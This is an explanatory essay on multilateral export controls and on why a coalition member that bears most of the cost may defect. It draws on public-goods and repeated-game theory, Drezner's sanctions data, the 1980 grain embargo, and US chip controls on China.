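# Multilateral export controls when one member bears most of the cost

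## What are multilateral export controls, and who pays for them?

An export control is a legal rule that bars firms from sending certain goods, software or know-how abroad without their government's permission. Governments use such rules mostly to keep military technology, and civilian technology with military uses, away from rivals. A control is multilateral when several supplier states apply similar rules to the same goods. The best-known case is CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies restricted trade with the Soviet bloc during the Cold War. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno 2025) describes its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, which has 42 participating states, as far looser. Since October 2022 the United States has been trying to build a smaller group to restrict China's access to advanced chips, which developers need to train and run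 AI systems, and to the machines that make those chips.

States that restrict trade together (a coalition) rarely lose equally. Usually one of them, the leading state, starts the restriction and recruits the others. The high-cost member is the one whose losses from complying are largest relative to its gains, and it may or may not be the leading state. Its choices matter because one supplier that keeps selling can undo much of what the others' restrictions achieve.

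### Denial and coercion

Export controls and sanctions have different purposes, although some specialists count controls as a kind of sanction. *Hit It with Your Best Shot* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, uses "sanction" for any economic measure that a government uses for political pressure, including export controls and tariffs. A government that imposes a sanction wants a concession, such as the withdrawal of an army, so it penalizes the target's present policy and offers relief in return for a change. A government that imposes an export control mainly wants to deny the target something. The Diplomat's *Why US Export Control Policy Matters* (2020) uses the strategist Thomas Schelling's distinction between "brute force" and coercion, and places controls closer to brute force because the target generally cannot escape them by behaving better. Førland (1991), in *'Economic Warfare'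 and 'Strategic Goods'*, similarly argued that calling CoCom's embargo a sanction is misleading, since its members meant to weaken Soviet military capability and had no plan to change Soviet conduct.

A sanction therefore succeeds when the target concedes, while a control succeeds to the extent that it leaves the target less capable than it would have been under free trade. Nobody can observe how capable the target would have been, so officials tend to judge controls by the size of the technological lead instead. According to *Change and Continuity in US Export Control Policy*, in Issues in Science and Technology, the main goal of the US system from the 1970s was a lead of at least one technological generation. Even a lasting lead is weak evidence that the control worked, because the target may have fallen behind for unrelated reasons.

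The difference also affects how long a coalition must hold together. Sanctions can end when the target gives way, but export controls have no such endpoint. Members bear the cost for as long as they want to keep their lead, which gives the high-cost member more time to tire of bearing it. Threats also work differently. If a target concedes to a threat of sanctions, the coalition bears no cost, but a threat to withhold machines denies the target nothing and gives it a reason to stock up. Lind and Mastanduno report that Chinese firms did so between the US announcement of chip controls and the matching announcements by its partners.

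In practice, export controls are hard to separate from sanctions. The U.S. Code's *Statement of policy* (2018) permits controls on items that would add significantly to another country's military potential, but also controls that further US foreign policy. In April 2025 the Trump administration restricted sales to China of the H20, a chip that the US firm Nvidia had designed to fall within earlier limits. By August it had allowed sales again, reportedly in exchange for looser Chinese controls on critical minerals. One would expect such a trade with a sanction, but it is awkward for partners, who may have given up sales to help keep technology from a country before the leading state trades the restriction away.

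### How a control works

The basic tool of export control is the licence. An exporter applies to its own government, which grants the application, refuses it or attaches conditions. A control list is the technical list of items that need a licence. The US version, the Commerce Control List, has ten categories, from nuclear materials to propulsion systems, according to *Definitions of Terms* from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the licensing office of the US Commerce Department.

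Listed items can still be exported if officials approve a license, so the strictness of a control depends largely on how they treat applications. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse unless the applicant can show a strong reason for an exception. Case-by-case review has no such presumption. Two states with identical lists can therefore run very different controls. Wassenaar members share a list, but each decides for itself whether to license a given export, a rule known as national discretion.

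Many listed items are dual-use goods, which the US Export Administration Regulations define as items with civil uses as well as uses related to the military, terrorism or weapons of mass destruction. Officials therefore can't judge the danger from the item alone, and they also ask about the end user, the person who finally uses the item (not a dealer or freight forwarder). *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, a 2025 report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), distinguishes four types of US control. List-based controls cover items. End-user controls cover named buyers, chiefly those on a blacklist called the Entity List. End-use controls cover purposes, such as making advanced chips. Services controls cover what US firms and citizens may do for a foreign customer. Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States also applies its law to certain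 foreign-made goods that contain US technology or were produced with it. CSIS found that no ally has a meaningful equivalent of that rule, and that most have weaker versions of the other tools or none. As a result, an ally that joins a US restriction often applies only part of it.

### Why one supplier is rarely enough

If the target can buy an equally good item elsewhere, a supplier's refusal to sell only shifts the sale to a competitor. Drezner (2000), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions*, cites a result from trade theory that, where goods are close substitutes, only a state with more than half the productive capacity for a good can worsen the target's terms of trade. Denying the target the good altogether probably requires a larger share, since the remaining suppliers must be unable to meet the target's needs at any price it is willing to pay.

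The U.S. Congress wrote a version of this test into law in 1977. The test was whether the goods were available abroad without restriction, in significant quantities and at comparable quality. A president who kept a control on national security grounds even though the goods were available abroad had to open negotiations with the governments of the other supplier countries. The current U.S. statute describes multilateral controls as the most effective kind. In December 2024 Gina Raimondo, then U.S. commerce secretary, said she had to be sure that China could not "just buy this stuff from Japan or Korea or the Europeans".

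### What compliance costs

Lost sales are the most visible cost. Exporters lose the target's business or, as the Cato Institute's *Why We Should Be Wary of Export Controls* points out, have to sell at lower prices. They can also lose sales of unrestricted goods. The Diplomat (2024) observed that Chinese buyers have a reason to leave US suppliers of these goods if they fear further restrictions.

A second cost is lost research funding, because firms pay for research out of sales. Suppose a toolmaker sells $10 billion of machines a year and spends 15% of that, $1.5 billion, on developing the next model. The next model costs the same to develop however many machines the firm sells. If the firm loses a fifth of its sales, it must either cut its research budget by $300 million or spend almost 19% of its sales on research. If a foreign rival picks up the lost orders, the rival's research budget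 grows.

Retaliation can hit industries that sell nothing on the control list. China supplies most of the world's graphite, antimony, germanium and gallium, and has repeatedly restricted exports of such minerals in response to US controls. Lind and Mastanduno note that China can also sanction individual firms and withhold approval for mergers. When the Netherlands moved towards the US position on chips, the Chinese ambassador there publicly warned of consequences.

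Over time, the coalition's firms also lose sales as the target develops its own substitutes. A target that cannot import has a strong reason to fund domestic producers, which may later compete with the coalition's firms in other markets too. CSIS's *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* argues that unilateral US controls greatly sped up Chinese efforts to do without US chipmaking tools. How much the controls contributed is disputed. China's ambition to end its dependence on foreign tools long predates the controls, according to CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*. If that is right, foreign toolmakers would have lost some of these sales anyway, and the cost of the controls is only the sales lost because the shift happened sooner.

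The final cost is administration. Exporters need compliance staff, and governments need licensing officers and investigators. A longer control list brings more license applications, and Drezner considers the cost of policing thousands of private traders extremely high.

### Cost compared with what?

The member that loses the most money, or the largest share of its GDP, is not necessarily the high-cost member. The following figures are invented and are in billions of dollars a year. "Benefit" is what the restriction is worth to each state's own security.

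| State | GDP | Loss | Benefit | Loss as share of GDP | Loss divided by benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20,000 | 10 | 40 | 0.05% | 0.25 |
| B | 1,000 | 3 | 1 | 0.3% | 3 |
| C | 500 | 3 | 6 | 0.6% | 0.5 |

A loses the most money and C the largest share of its economy, but B is the high-cost member because only B loses more than the restriction is worth to it. B therefore fails the economists' participation condition, which requires that a member be at least as well off inside the arrangement as outside it. Unless another state compensates B, it is likely to stay out or comply half-heartedly. C could be a loyal member despite losing a larger share of its economy if, for example, it borders the target and has good reason to fear it.

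GDP still matters, because it indicates how easily a state can absorb a loss. But nobody publishes figures for how much each state benefits from the controls. Lind and Mastanduno judge that the United States has more at stake than its partners in the security contest with China, while Europe and East Asia have more at stake in trade. Partners' stakes also differ from one another. Japan has a territorial dispute with China and the Netherlands faces no direct threat from it, so a loss of the same share of GDP may be easier for the Japanese government to defend than for the Dutch. Governments also have an incentive to understate their benefit when they bargain over terms, so their own statements are weak evidence.

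Sometimes the member that bears most of the cost is the leading state itself. It stops its own firms from selling while foreign competitors remain free to do so, and much of its diplomacy is aimed at spreading the loss. The risk is that its exporters persuade it to relent. In other cases a joining state bears most of the cost, because its firms hold the market that the leading state wants closed. The leading state may then ask for too much, since others pay. The state with the most trade to cut off tends to have both the most leverage and the most to lose. According to NDU Press (2018), the European Union had more leverage over Russia than the United States did because of its extensive economic ties. The partner whose help is most valuable to the leading state may therefore well be the one that loses most by helping.

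### Four ways a restriction leaks

Suppose three countries, Arvia, Belmora and Cadria, make a machine that polishes precision mirrors, which are useful for telescopes and missile guidance. A fourth country, Dorvia, buys 100 machines a year: 50 from Arvia, 30 from Belmora and 20 from Cadria. Arvia is alarmed by Dorvia's missiles, so it bans sales of the machine to Dorvia and persuades Belmora to do the same. Cadria is just as alarmed but does not join the ban.

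Cadria goes on selling Dorvia its usual 20 machines. This is free-riding, because Cadria is safer with Dorvia 80 machines short but has given up nothing itself. Then Cadria's manufacturer adds a second shift and sells Dorvia 60. The extra 40 are backfilling, since they replace machines that Arvian and Belmoran firms may no longer supply. This breaks no Cadrian law. A Belmoran dealer also sells ten machines to a university in a fifth country, which quietly forwards them to Dorvia. That is sanctions busting, because the dealer has breached Belmora's rules. Two years later the Belmoran government, under pressure from its own manufacturer, announces that it will license sales again. This is backsliding. Belmora's 30 machines a year return, and the dealer no longer has a reason to sell through the university. Dorvia now gets 90 machines out of 100, so Arvia is giving up 50 sales a year to deny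 its rival ten machines.

According to Drezner, inspections and penalties can make sanctions busting more expensive but will not end it. They do nothing about a government that openly changes its mind. Threats to punish such a government are not very credible, because once it has left, the others may no longer want to carry them out, so he expects inducements to work better. To counter backfilling, Arvia can try to recruit Cadria, or reach Cadria's manufacturer through something like the foreign direct product rule if the machine contains Arvian technology. Cato Unbound's *Why Sanctions Busting Leads to Broken Sanctions Policies* (2014) uses "sanctions busting" more broadly, to include trade and aid from states that never joined, which here would count as free-riding or backfilling.

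### The chip supply chain

US firms such as Nvidia lead in designing advanced chips, and two other US firms, Cadence and Synopsys, are among the main suppliers of design software. IAPS's *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls* describes how a thin silicon disk then passes through hundreds of steps on dozens of distinct machines in a factory called a fab. Taiwan's TSMC is at the frontier for processors, and South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix are leading makers of memory chips. The equipment in the fabs comes mainly from the United States, the Netherlands and Japan. The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on silicon. It also sells the older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines that Chinese fabs use in their place. The toolmakers do most of the servicing, which covers repair, spare parts, calibration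 and software updates, so these three countries keep some influence over machines sold years ago. Who bears the cost of an export control depends on which product it restricts. A ban on exporting finished AI chips takes sales first from US designers, while a ban on lithography machines or their upkeep falls heavily on ASML, whose government did not start the restriction.

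## Why would a state break a restriction whose aim it shares?

A government may sincerely want to keep a technology from a rival and still let its own firms sell it to that rival. It may expect the other suppliers to withhold the technology without its help, or it may lose more from the restriction than it gains from the rival's weakness, and so prefer no restriction at all. The two cases look alike from outside because the rival gets the technology in both, but a remedy for one may do nothing for the other.

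### Denial as a public good

Economists call something a public good when its providers cannot feasibly exclude anyone from it and one more beneficiary takes little or nothing away from the rest. National defence is the usual example. Denial fits the definition fairly well, since Cadria had not joined the ban but was still safer with Dorvia short of mirror-polishing machines.

The economist Mancur Olson explained in the 1960s why groups tend to provide too little of such goods. Olson (2008), in *collective action*, gives the example of producers who hold back supply to raise the price. A firm that keeps producing as before also gets the higher price, so it has no reason of its own to join in. A supplier outside an export control is in a similar position.

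How much this matters depends on the size of the group. Suppose an effort costs 8 to the state that makes it and is worth 60 to the group, spread evenly. In a group of two, each member would gain 30, so either would make the effort alone if it had to. In a group of ten, each would gain only 6, so nobody would make it. Members of a small group also notice what the others do and can bargain over it. Olson thought large groups could overcome the problem only through selective incentives, which are rewards or penalties that depend on whether a member has done its part. Most advanced chipmaking equipment comes from three countries, so its suppliers are a promising group in terms of size, although these countries differ from one another, unlike the members in the example.

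### Why large members carry more

Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, asked why the large members of NATO spent a bigger share of their incomes on defence than the small ones. They called a member "larger" if it put a higher absolute value on the common good, usually because its economy was bigger, but possibly because it bordered the enemy. Their answer, which assumes nothing about generosity, is that each state keeps buying defence until one more unit is worth less to it than the unit costs.

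Suppose a unit costs 5. Big values its first five units at 14, 11, 8, 6 and 4, and Little values each of them at half as much. Alone, Big would buy four units and Little two. Once they are allies, each benefits from what the other buys. Big still buys four, since the fourth is worth 6 to it. Little would then get only 2 from a fifth, so it buys nothing. Little gets a third of the total benefit and pays none of the cost. The alliance also buys too few units, because a fifth would cost 5 and be worth 6 to the two together, yet neither will buy it.

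In the full model, Big pays more than its share but not everything, because the model allows for the strain on a state that has already spent heavily and for the spare money of one that gets its defence free. Olson and Zeckhauser also described two conditions under which the imbalance shrinks. In all-out war, a state may keep up its own effort however much its allies add, as Britain did between 1941 and 1944 while American strength grew. States also contribute more when their forces serve a purely national purpose, such as Portugal's campaign against the independence movement in Angola. Portugal was one of NATO's poorest members, but in 1964 it spent 7.7% of its national product on defence, a larger share than any member except the United States.

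Their evidence was a moderate rank correlation of 0.49, among fourteen countries in one year, between the size of a member's economy and the share of it spent on defence. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two orderings matched exactly. Kwon (1998), in *Retests on the Theory of Collective Action*, found that the model, with economic size as its main indicator, had lost its predictive power by the 1970s. The basic idea has held up better in the oil cartel OPEC, where members contribute by holding back sales. Zeckhauser notes that Saudi Arabia, the biggest producer, had to make disproportionately deep cuts to keep the price high.

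Olson and Zeckhauser's alliance model assumes that an extra unit of defence costs every member about the same. They thought the real differences were too small to upset their conclusions, but with export controls the differences can be enormous. The United States can raise its own defence budget when an ally spends too little, but it can't make up for a Dutch sale by stopping more American ones if no American firm makes the machine. The burden then falls on whichever country has the sales, which may be a small country that cares only moderately about the result. This can reverse Olson's "exploitation of the great by the small". The theory still helps to explain why the United States starts such restrictions and does most of the recruiting, since it probably values the result most.

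### When one supplier can undo the rest

In the alliance model contributions add up, so a missing one makes the total a little smaller. Some other public goods depend on the smallest contribution. If several farmers share a field and each looks after one stretch of the fence, the cattle leave by the lowest stretch, however high the others are. Jack Hirshleifer introduced this case in 1983 as the weakest-link rule. Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, writes it as X = min(x₁, x₂, …), where each x is one member's contribution and X is the amount everybody gets. Nobody has a reason to give more than the least willing member, so that member sets the level for all.

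Whether an export control follows this rule depends on spare capacity. Suppose the target wants N machines a year and suppliers outside the coalition can make K of them. The coalition then denies the target N − K machines, or none if K is at least N. Dorvia wanted 100. If Cadria, the one country outside the ban, can make only 20 for Dorvia, the others still deny it 80, and each supplier that joins the ban increases the number denied. If Cadria can make all 100, the others deny Dorvia nothing. To meet the target's full demand, a state in Cadria's position needs a good enough product and room to expand, but it does not need to be the only supplier at the outset.

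An outsider also needs time to build capacity, so a restriction may begin as the kind where contributions add up and move towards the weakest-link kind as the outsider hires staff and enlarges its factory. In between, every contribution matters, but the smallest matters most. Cornes (2007), in *Weak Links, Good Shots*, calls goods of this intermediate kind "weaker link" goods. A restriction is of this kind when the outsider's machines are slower or less precise, because the target can still use them, but at higher cost or lower quality.

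A different rule applies when the target needs several products that cannot replace one another, as a chip factory does. If one country is the only source of an essential machine, its refusal to sell may be enough to stop production, whatever the others sell. Hirshleifer called this kind of public good best-shot, because the largest single contribution decides the outcome. Each sole supplier can then argue that another should make the sacrifice. A government might fairly ask why its lithography firm should lose a market when another country could withhold an equally essential tool. The argument is weaker if the target may learn to make one of the tools, since a ban on the other could still stop production.

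*An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) compared these rules in experiments where players moved in turn. As theory predicted, players free-rode least under the weakest-link rule and most under the best-shot rule. If a whole fence fails when one farmer neglects his stretch, he can't benefit from his neighbours' work without doing his own. So when one defector can ruin a restriction, members that gain from it have a good reason to comply.

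That comfort depends on knowing that the others gain too. Barbieri and Malueg, in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, studied weakest-link goods when each participant knows only its own cost of contributing. They found several possible equilibria, even the best of which was inefficient. In an export-control coalition, if Arvia suspects that Cadria's losses are too high for it to keep the controls in place, Arvia's own sacrifice looks wasted, and it may drop the controls first.

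Which rule a restriction follows has to be determined from evidence. In *Alternative Collective-Goods Models of Military Alliances*, Conybeare, Murdoch and Sandler (1994) devised a statistical test to tell weakest-link from best-shot alliances and applied it to four, including the Triple Entente and the Warsaw Pact. Sandler (2006) extends the distinction to efforts to curb the spread of weapons and argues that the policy implications can differ profoundly between rules. For an export control, the relevant facts are how many firms make a usable substitute, where they are and how fast they can expand.

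### A member that loses by belonging

In the example below, the members have different costs as well as different benefits. The figures are invented, and a single defector destroys the benefit for everyone.

| State | Yearly benefit of full denial | Yearly cost of complying | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 10 | +50 |
| B | 20 | 10 | +10 |
| C | 10 | 30 | −20 |
| Group | 90 | 50 | +40 |

The restriction is worthwhile for the group, which gains 40 a year overall. A and B together gain 60, but C loses 20. C shares the restriction's aim and gets 10 a year from it, but complying costs it 30. If C leaves, the benefit disappears, A and B have no reason to continue, and every member's net gain is zero. C prefers zero to a loss of 20, so it leaves unless A and B pay it at least 20 a year, which they can afford from their gain of 60.

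C would be better off if the restriction had never existed, so its participation condition has failed. This differs from free-riding, in which a state wants the restriction to continue while others bear the cost. B could free-ride if the rule changed so that the coalition kept part of the benefit after one member left. B could then leave, avoid the cost and still receive that part of the benefit.

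| Benefit that survives one departure | B's net gain outside (inside: +10) | C's net gain outside (inside: −20) | Payment needed to keep B | Payment needed to keep C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Half | +10 | +5 | 0 | 25 |
| Four fifths | +16 | +8 | 6 | 28 |

If none of the restriction's effect would survive a departure, it is in B's own interest to stay. If four fifths would survive, B gains more by leaving and free-riding on the others. The weakest-link rule therefore gives B a reason to stay, but not C. A might also tell B that the whole restriction will end if B leaves, which would give B a reason to stay if it believed A. The same threat would not deter C, because C wants the restriction to end.

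The sum of 20 is a minimum. It leaves out whatever C could earn by backfilling while A and B still hold back, and it assumes that everyone knows C's true loss. C has an incentive to claim a loss of 35, and A has an incentive to reply that C is exaggerating. Even if A and B believe the figures, they must still settle who pays, and James Fearon has argued that parties bargain harder over terms they expect to last. Zeckhauser, in *Mancur Olson and the Tragedy of the Unbalanced Commons*, describes a similar quarrel in climate negotiations, where each country favours whatever principle would give it the smaller cut in emissions. So a coalition can fail even though every member would gain from some division of the costs.

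A participation condition that fails in the table could also hold under different circumstances. C's benefit would rise if the target threatened C directly, and its cost would fall if its firm found other customers. C's government may also value good relations with A for reasons unrelated to the restriction, so a government that seems to comply at a loss may be weighing a benefit that the trade figures leave out.

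### How patient must a member be?

Suppose A and B do pay C enough to join. C now gains a little every year, but it could gain much more in a single year by selling while the others hold back. B is similarly tempted. Game theorists model this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if neither defects than if both do. Players who meet only once both defect, but the prospect of losing future cooperation may restrain them if they expect to meet again. Taylor, in *Introduction to The Possibility of Cooperation*, finds this contrast in political philosophy between Hobbes, who in effect analysed a single round, and Hume, who allowed for time and for people's habit of discounting later benefits.

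Three yearly payoffs matter, all measured against a world without the restriction. T, the temptation, is what a member gets in a year when it sells and the others do not. R is what it gets in a year of cooperation. P, the punishment, is what it gets each year after the coalition collapses. The discount factor, δ, is the value today of one dollar a year from now. If δ is 0.9, that dollar is worth 90 cents today.

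A member that cooperates forever receives R + δR + δ²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). If it defects, and the others respond by ending cooperation for good, it receives T once and P in every later year, which adds up to T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperation pays at least as well when

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

Suppose P is 0, and B gets 10 a year from cooperation but could earn 25 in a year of selling alone. B needs a discount factor of at least 15/25, or 0.60, to keep cooperating. Now suppose A and B pay C 23 a year, which leaves C with 3 a year from cooperation, and C could earn 28 by defecting. C needs a discount factor of at least 25/28, or about 0.89. If both governments have a discount factor of 0.80, B keeps cooperating because that is worth 50 to it and defecting is worth 25, but C defects because cooperation is worth 15 to it and defecting is worth 28.

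Paying C the minimum would be a mistake, because a payment that makes C willing to sign may be too small to keep it from cheating afterwards. Suppose C receives the payment at the end of each year, and only if it has complied. With no payment, the formula requires a discount factor of 48/28, which is above 1, so C will cheat however patient it is. At 20 a year, the minimum, C gets zero from cooperation and the required discount factor is 1, which means C must care about the distant future as much as about today. At 26 a year, the required discount factor falls to about 0.79.

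A government's discount factor reflects both its patience and the chance that the coalition will still exist next year. Suppose C's ministers value next year's gains at 95% of this year's but see a one-in-ten chance that an election abroad, or a deal between the leading state and the target, will end the restriction. Their effective discount factor is 0.95 × 0.90, or about 0.86, which would be more than enough to keep B complying but is too low to keep C complying. The chance that the target will soon make its own machines also lowers the factor, since the benefit of denial would then end.

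The other members' compliance makes matters worse in one respect, because it raises T. When all suppliers sell, they compete for the target's orders and hold one another's prices down. As others stop selling, a remaining supplier can sell more machines and charge more for each, so defection becomes more profitable for each member when the coalition includes almost every supplier. If B's temptation rises from 25 to 40, while it still gets 10 from cooperation, the discount factor it needs rises from 0.60 to 0.75.

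Slow detection also makes a breach more attractive. If the others need two years to notice it, the defector collects T twice, and the required discount factor becomes the square root of the earlier figure. It rises from 0.60 to 0.77 for B and from 0.89 to 0.94 for C. Better monitoring would therefore help keep C compliant even if the rules and payments stayed the same.

The punishment is probably the least realistic part of the model, because it requires the others to end cooperation for good after one breach, although they might prefer to preserve what cooperation they can. If B expects the others to continue without it, and would still get a benefit of 5 a year, it needs a discount factor of 0.75 instead of 0.60. Olson and Zeckhauser saw a similar weakness in alliances, where a large member has trouble credibly threatening to withhold its contribution because it would suffer most from doing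 so. Penalties from outside the arrangement lower the discount factor a member needs. If defection would also cost C 10 a year in lost market access, P becomes −10 and C's threshold drops from 0.89 to 0.66. Even a discount factor above the threshold doesn't guarantee cooperation, because defecting is still a member's best reply if it expects the others to defect.

### When a government does not police its own firms

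In practice, a government makes the rule, firms decide whether to obey it, and officials decide how closely to check for violations, though the analysis so far has treated each state as a single actor. A state can therefore stay in the coalition and keep the agreed control list but still allow restricted machines to be exported.

*When are Sanctions Effective?* (Navin Bapat and Bo Ram Kwon, 2015) adds this step to a model of bargaining between a sanctioning government and its target. Firms may keep trading with the target if they expect their government to ignore it. The government has a reason to, because strict enforcement lets foreign competitors take its firms' place in the target's market. The firms then lose income, and the government loses influence because it has less trade to threaten next time. But if the government enforces the sanction weakly, the sanction does too little harm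 to the target to matter.

A government that shares the restriction's aim may still choose not to enforce it if competitors would replace enough of the lost sales. Suppose that keeping one machine from the target is worth 3 to a government and that the lost sale costs its economy 1. If no competitor replaces the machine, strict enforcement gains the government 2. If competitors replace three machines in four, each blocked sale is worth only 0.75 on average and still costs 1. The government then does better by not enforcing the restriction, although it wants denial just as much as before. In this example, the break-even point is when competitors replace two thirds of the machines. One member's weak enforcement can therefore give another member a reason to enforce weakly too.

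The larger the share of the target's market a government's firms hold, the more harm the government can do by restricting trade, but the more valuable the market position it risks losing. If the share is small, even strict enforcement does little harm. By this logic, sanctions should work best when the share is large enough to matter but not so large that the government is reluctant to stop the trade. This reasoning depends on competitors being able to take over the market. A government whose firms are the only suppliers still loses sales when it enforces strictly, but it loses no ground to rivals while the monopoly lasts.

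This argument is difficult to test because governments seldom reveal how strictly they enforce sanctions. Bapat, in *Sanctions Research*, describes work to extend the Threat and Imposition of Sanctions dataset to all cases from 1945 to 2005. Researchers can use such records to check whether sanctions succeed less often when the government that imposes them has a very large share of the target's market. A low success rate could result from weak enforcement or from governments with large shares taking on harder cases. The argument also fits export controls imperfectly, because Bapat and Kwon model a government that wants a concession from the target rather than one that wants to deny it goods, but their account of the decision about enforcement at home still applies.

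Whether a state can break a restriction without deciding to depends on the product. When a single firm makes a very large machine and sends its own engineers to install it, the government can hardly claim not to have noticed the sale. If it wants such sales to continue, it will probably have to license them where its partners can see. Chips and spare parts pass through many dealers in small packages, so an understaffed licensing office can let many through without anyone deciding to allow it.

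## Do coalitions achieve more than a state acting alone?

To recruit partners, a leading state may have to pay them, threaten them or soften its own policy to suit them, and some may still let restricted goods through. As of 2000, statistical studies of sanctions had found little evidence that this effort was worthwhile. According to Drezner, at least four had concluded that sanctions succeeded most often when the states imposing them cooperated least, and none had found a significant advantage for coalitions. In this research, a sanction succeeds when the target concedes something, so the results apply only partly to export controls.

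### Why did coalitions do so badly?

Drezner looked for an explanation in 110 episodes from a data set by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Elliott, which covered 1914 to 1990. *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007) later extended the data set to 174 case studies. The data set scores other states' cooperation with the leading state on a scale of 1 to 4.

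| Cooperation (score) | Episodes | Leading state's share of target's trade | Whole coalition's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (1) | 61 | 18.0% | 18.0% |
| Minor (2) | 24 | 18.3% | 20.3% |
| Modest (3) | 15 | 14.4% | 38.2% |
| Significant (4) | 10 | 21.1% | 56.2% |

Most leading states acted alone, and only one in eleven obtained significant cooperation. Their own share of the target's trade was similar at every level of cooperation, so they sought partners even when they had leverage.

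Drezner found no significant sign that cooperation is more common in territorial disputes or between hostile states, or that episodes with cooperation last longer. All three should hold if coalitions do badly because they form mainly in disputes that neither side is willing to lose.

Another possibility is that partners can agree only on a principle and then cannot accept a compromise that falls short of it. In late 1990 Iraq offered to leave Kuwait except for two strategic islands, and the coalition, which had united around Kuwait's sovereignty, had to refuse. If this problem were general, sanctions over violated sovereignty should attract more support from international organisations and last longer. The data showed no significant effect on either support or duration. The remaining possibility was weak enforcement, where members agree on a restriction and then fail to keep to it.

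### What the coefficients imply

Drezner's main test concerns the size of the target's concession, which he scores from 0, for none, to 4, for giving in completely to a major demand. His model adds up the influence of each factor on an index, and a higher index makes a large concession more likely. The part of the index that concerns coalitions is

−0.594C − 1.396S + 0.915(C × S),

where C is the cooperation score and S is 1 if an international organisation mandated or officially condoned the sanctions and 0 if none did.

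A state acting alone without an organisation's support has C = 1 and S = 0, so its sum is −0.594. An ad hoc coalition, which also lacks an organisation's support, has a sum of −2.376 when cooperation is significant (C = 4). This is 1.782 lower than acting alone. If an organisation supports the same coalition, the sum is −2.376 − 1.396 + 3.660 = −0.112, which is 0.482 higher than acting alone.

The table below gives these differences at each level of cooperation. The percentages only illustrate their scale. They are based on the assumptions that the model is an ordered probit, the type Drezner uses for concession size elsewhere in the article, and that a state acting alone would have an even chance of winning a particular concession.

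| Cooperation | Ad hoc: difference from acting alone | Chance | With an organisation: difference from acting alone | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50% | −0.48 | 32% |
| Minor | −0.59 | 28% | −0.16 | 44% |
| Modest | −1.19 | 12% | +0.16 | 56% |
| Significant | −1.78 | 4% | +0.48 | 69% |

On these figures, an ad hoc coalition does worse with more cooperation, and an organised coalition does better than a single state only with at least modest cooperation.

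The coefficient on cooperation, −0.594, is significant at the 1% level, and its interaction with organisational support, 0.915, is significant at the 5% level. The significant interaction means that cooperation works better with an organisation than without one. Whether an organised coalition also does better than a single state depends partly on the coefficient on organisational support, −1.396, which is not significant and has a standard error of about 1.2. These coefficients therefore do not establish Drezner's conclusion that an organised coalition is significantly more effective than a single state. Only 24 episodes had an organisation's support.

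The model also holds the target's economic costs constant, although raising those costs is the main reason to recruit partners. In a separate regression, each step up the cooperation scale raises the target's costs by 0.735% of GNP, and each extra 1% of GNP adds 0.206 to the concession index. Each step therefore adds about 0.15 to the index through higher costs, which offsets about a quarter of the 0.594-per-step penalty for ad hoc coalitions.

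### Why Drezner blames backsliding

Enforcement can fail through leaks or backsliding. Leaks occur when firms bust sanctions or when governments claim to cooperate but free-ride. Drezner reasoned that if leaks were the main problem, sanctions by ad hoc coalitions would cost the target no more than sanctions by a single state. The costs in the data, as a share of the target's GNP, were as follows.

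| Cooperation | All episodes | Ad hoc | With an organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.03% | 1.04% | 0.10% |
| Minor | 1.94% | 2.19% | 0.18% |
| Modest | 2.08% | 1.00% | 2.35% |
| Significant | 3.59% | 3.27% | 3.73% |

Costs rose with cooperation, from 1.03% to 3.59%. The regression showed no significant difference between coalitions with and without an organisation. Ad hoc coalitions hurt their targets more than single states did but won smaller concessions.

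His explanation is that the target expects an ad hoc coalition to fall apart. Suppose a coalition costs the target 3.3% of GNP a year but will probably collapse after one year, while a determined single state would cost it 1% a year for ten years. Holding out costs the target 3.3% of a year's GNP in total against the coalition and 10% against the single state, so the single state's weaker sanction gives it more reason to concede.

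One departure can also lead to others. Joining is more attractive when many states join, which helps a coalition form quickly even if most members are lukewarm, but the same effect speeds up its collapse. Drezner thinks international organisations prevent this in three ways. They can channel side payments to wavering members, as happened with Jordan and Turkey during the sanctions on Iraq. Their regular meetings reassure members that the others are still committed. They also let governments tell critics at home that withdrawal would weaken an organisation the country values for other reasons.

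The evidence for backsliding is indirect, since the model doesn't measure it. It also rests on few cases. If the cost table covers the same 110 episodes, we can use its averages to estimate roughly how many episodes are in each group. For modest cooperation, twelve organised episodes at 2.35% and three ad hoc ones at 1.00% give exactly the overall average of 2.08%. The same method suggests seven organised and three ad hoc episodes with significant cooperation. That would mean the whole data set has only about six broad ad hoc coalitions, so a few unusual ones could account for much of their poor record. The small number of cases would also explain the odd dip to 1.00% in the ad hoc column.

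### The grain embargo of 1980–81

Drezner's main illustration is the grain embargo that President Carter imposed on the Soviet Union after it invaded Afghanistan. Eight days after the announcement, the other main exporters (Canada, Australia, Argentina and the European Community) met and pledged to limit their sales and not exploit the US embargo. None of them endorsed the invasion, and all thought they would be better off if the Soviet Union was punished. Argentina was the most reluctant, but it went along because it believed the others wanted to.

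A few days later the Soviet Union offered Argentina 25% above the market price for a steady supply of grain. The Argentine agriculture minister then declared that his country would not take part, and in April 1980 Argentina signed a five-year agreement guaranteeing exports. Australia and then Canada began to sell more grain to the Soviet Union, whose imports reached a record 31 million metric tons in 1980. The United States was giving up sales with very little effect, and President Reagan, who had promised during his campaign to end the embargo, lifted it three months after taking office.

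In repeated-game terms, the target itself raised the temptation to defect, and it only had to tempt one supplier. This tactic works better for grain, which many countries export, than for lithography machines, which few countries can make.

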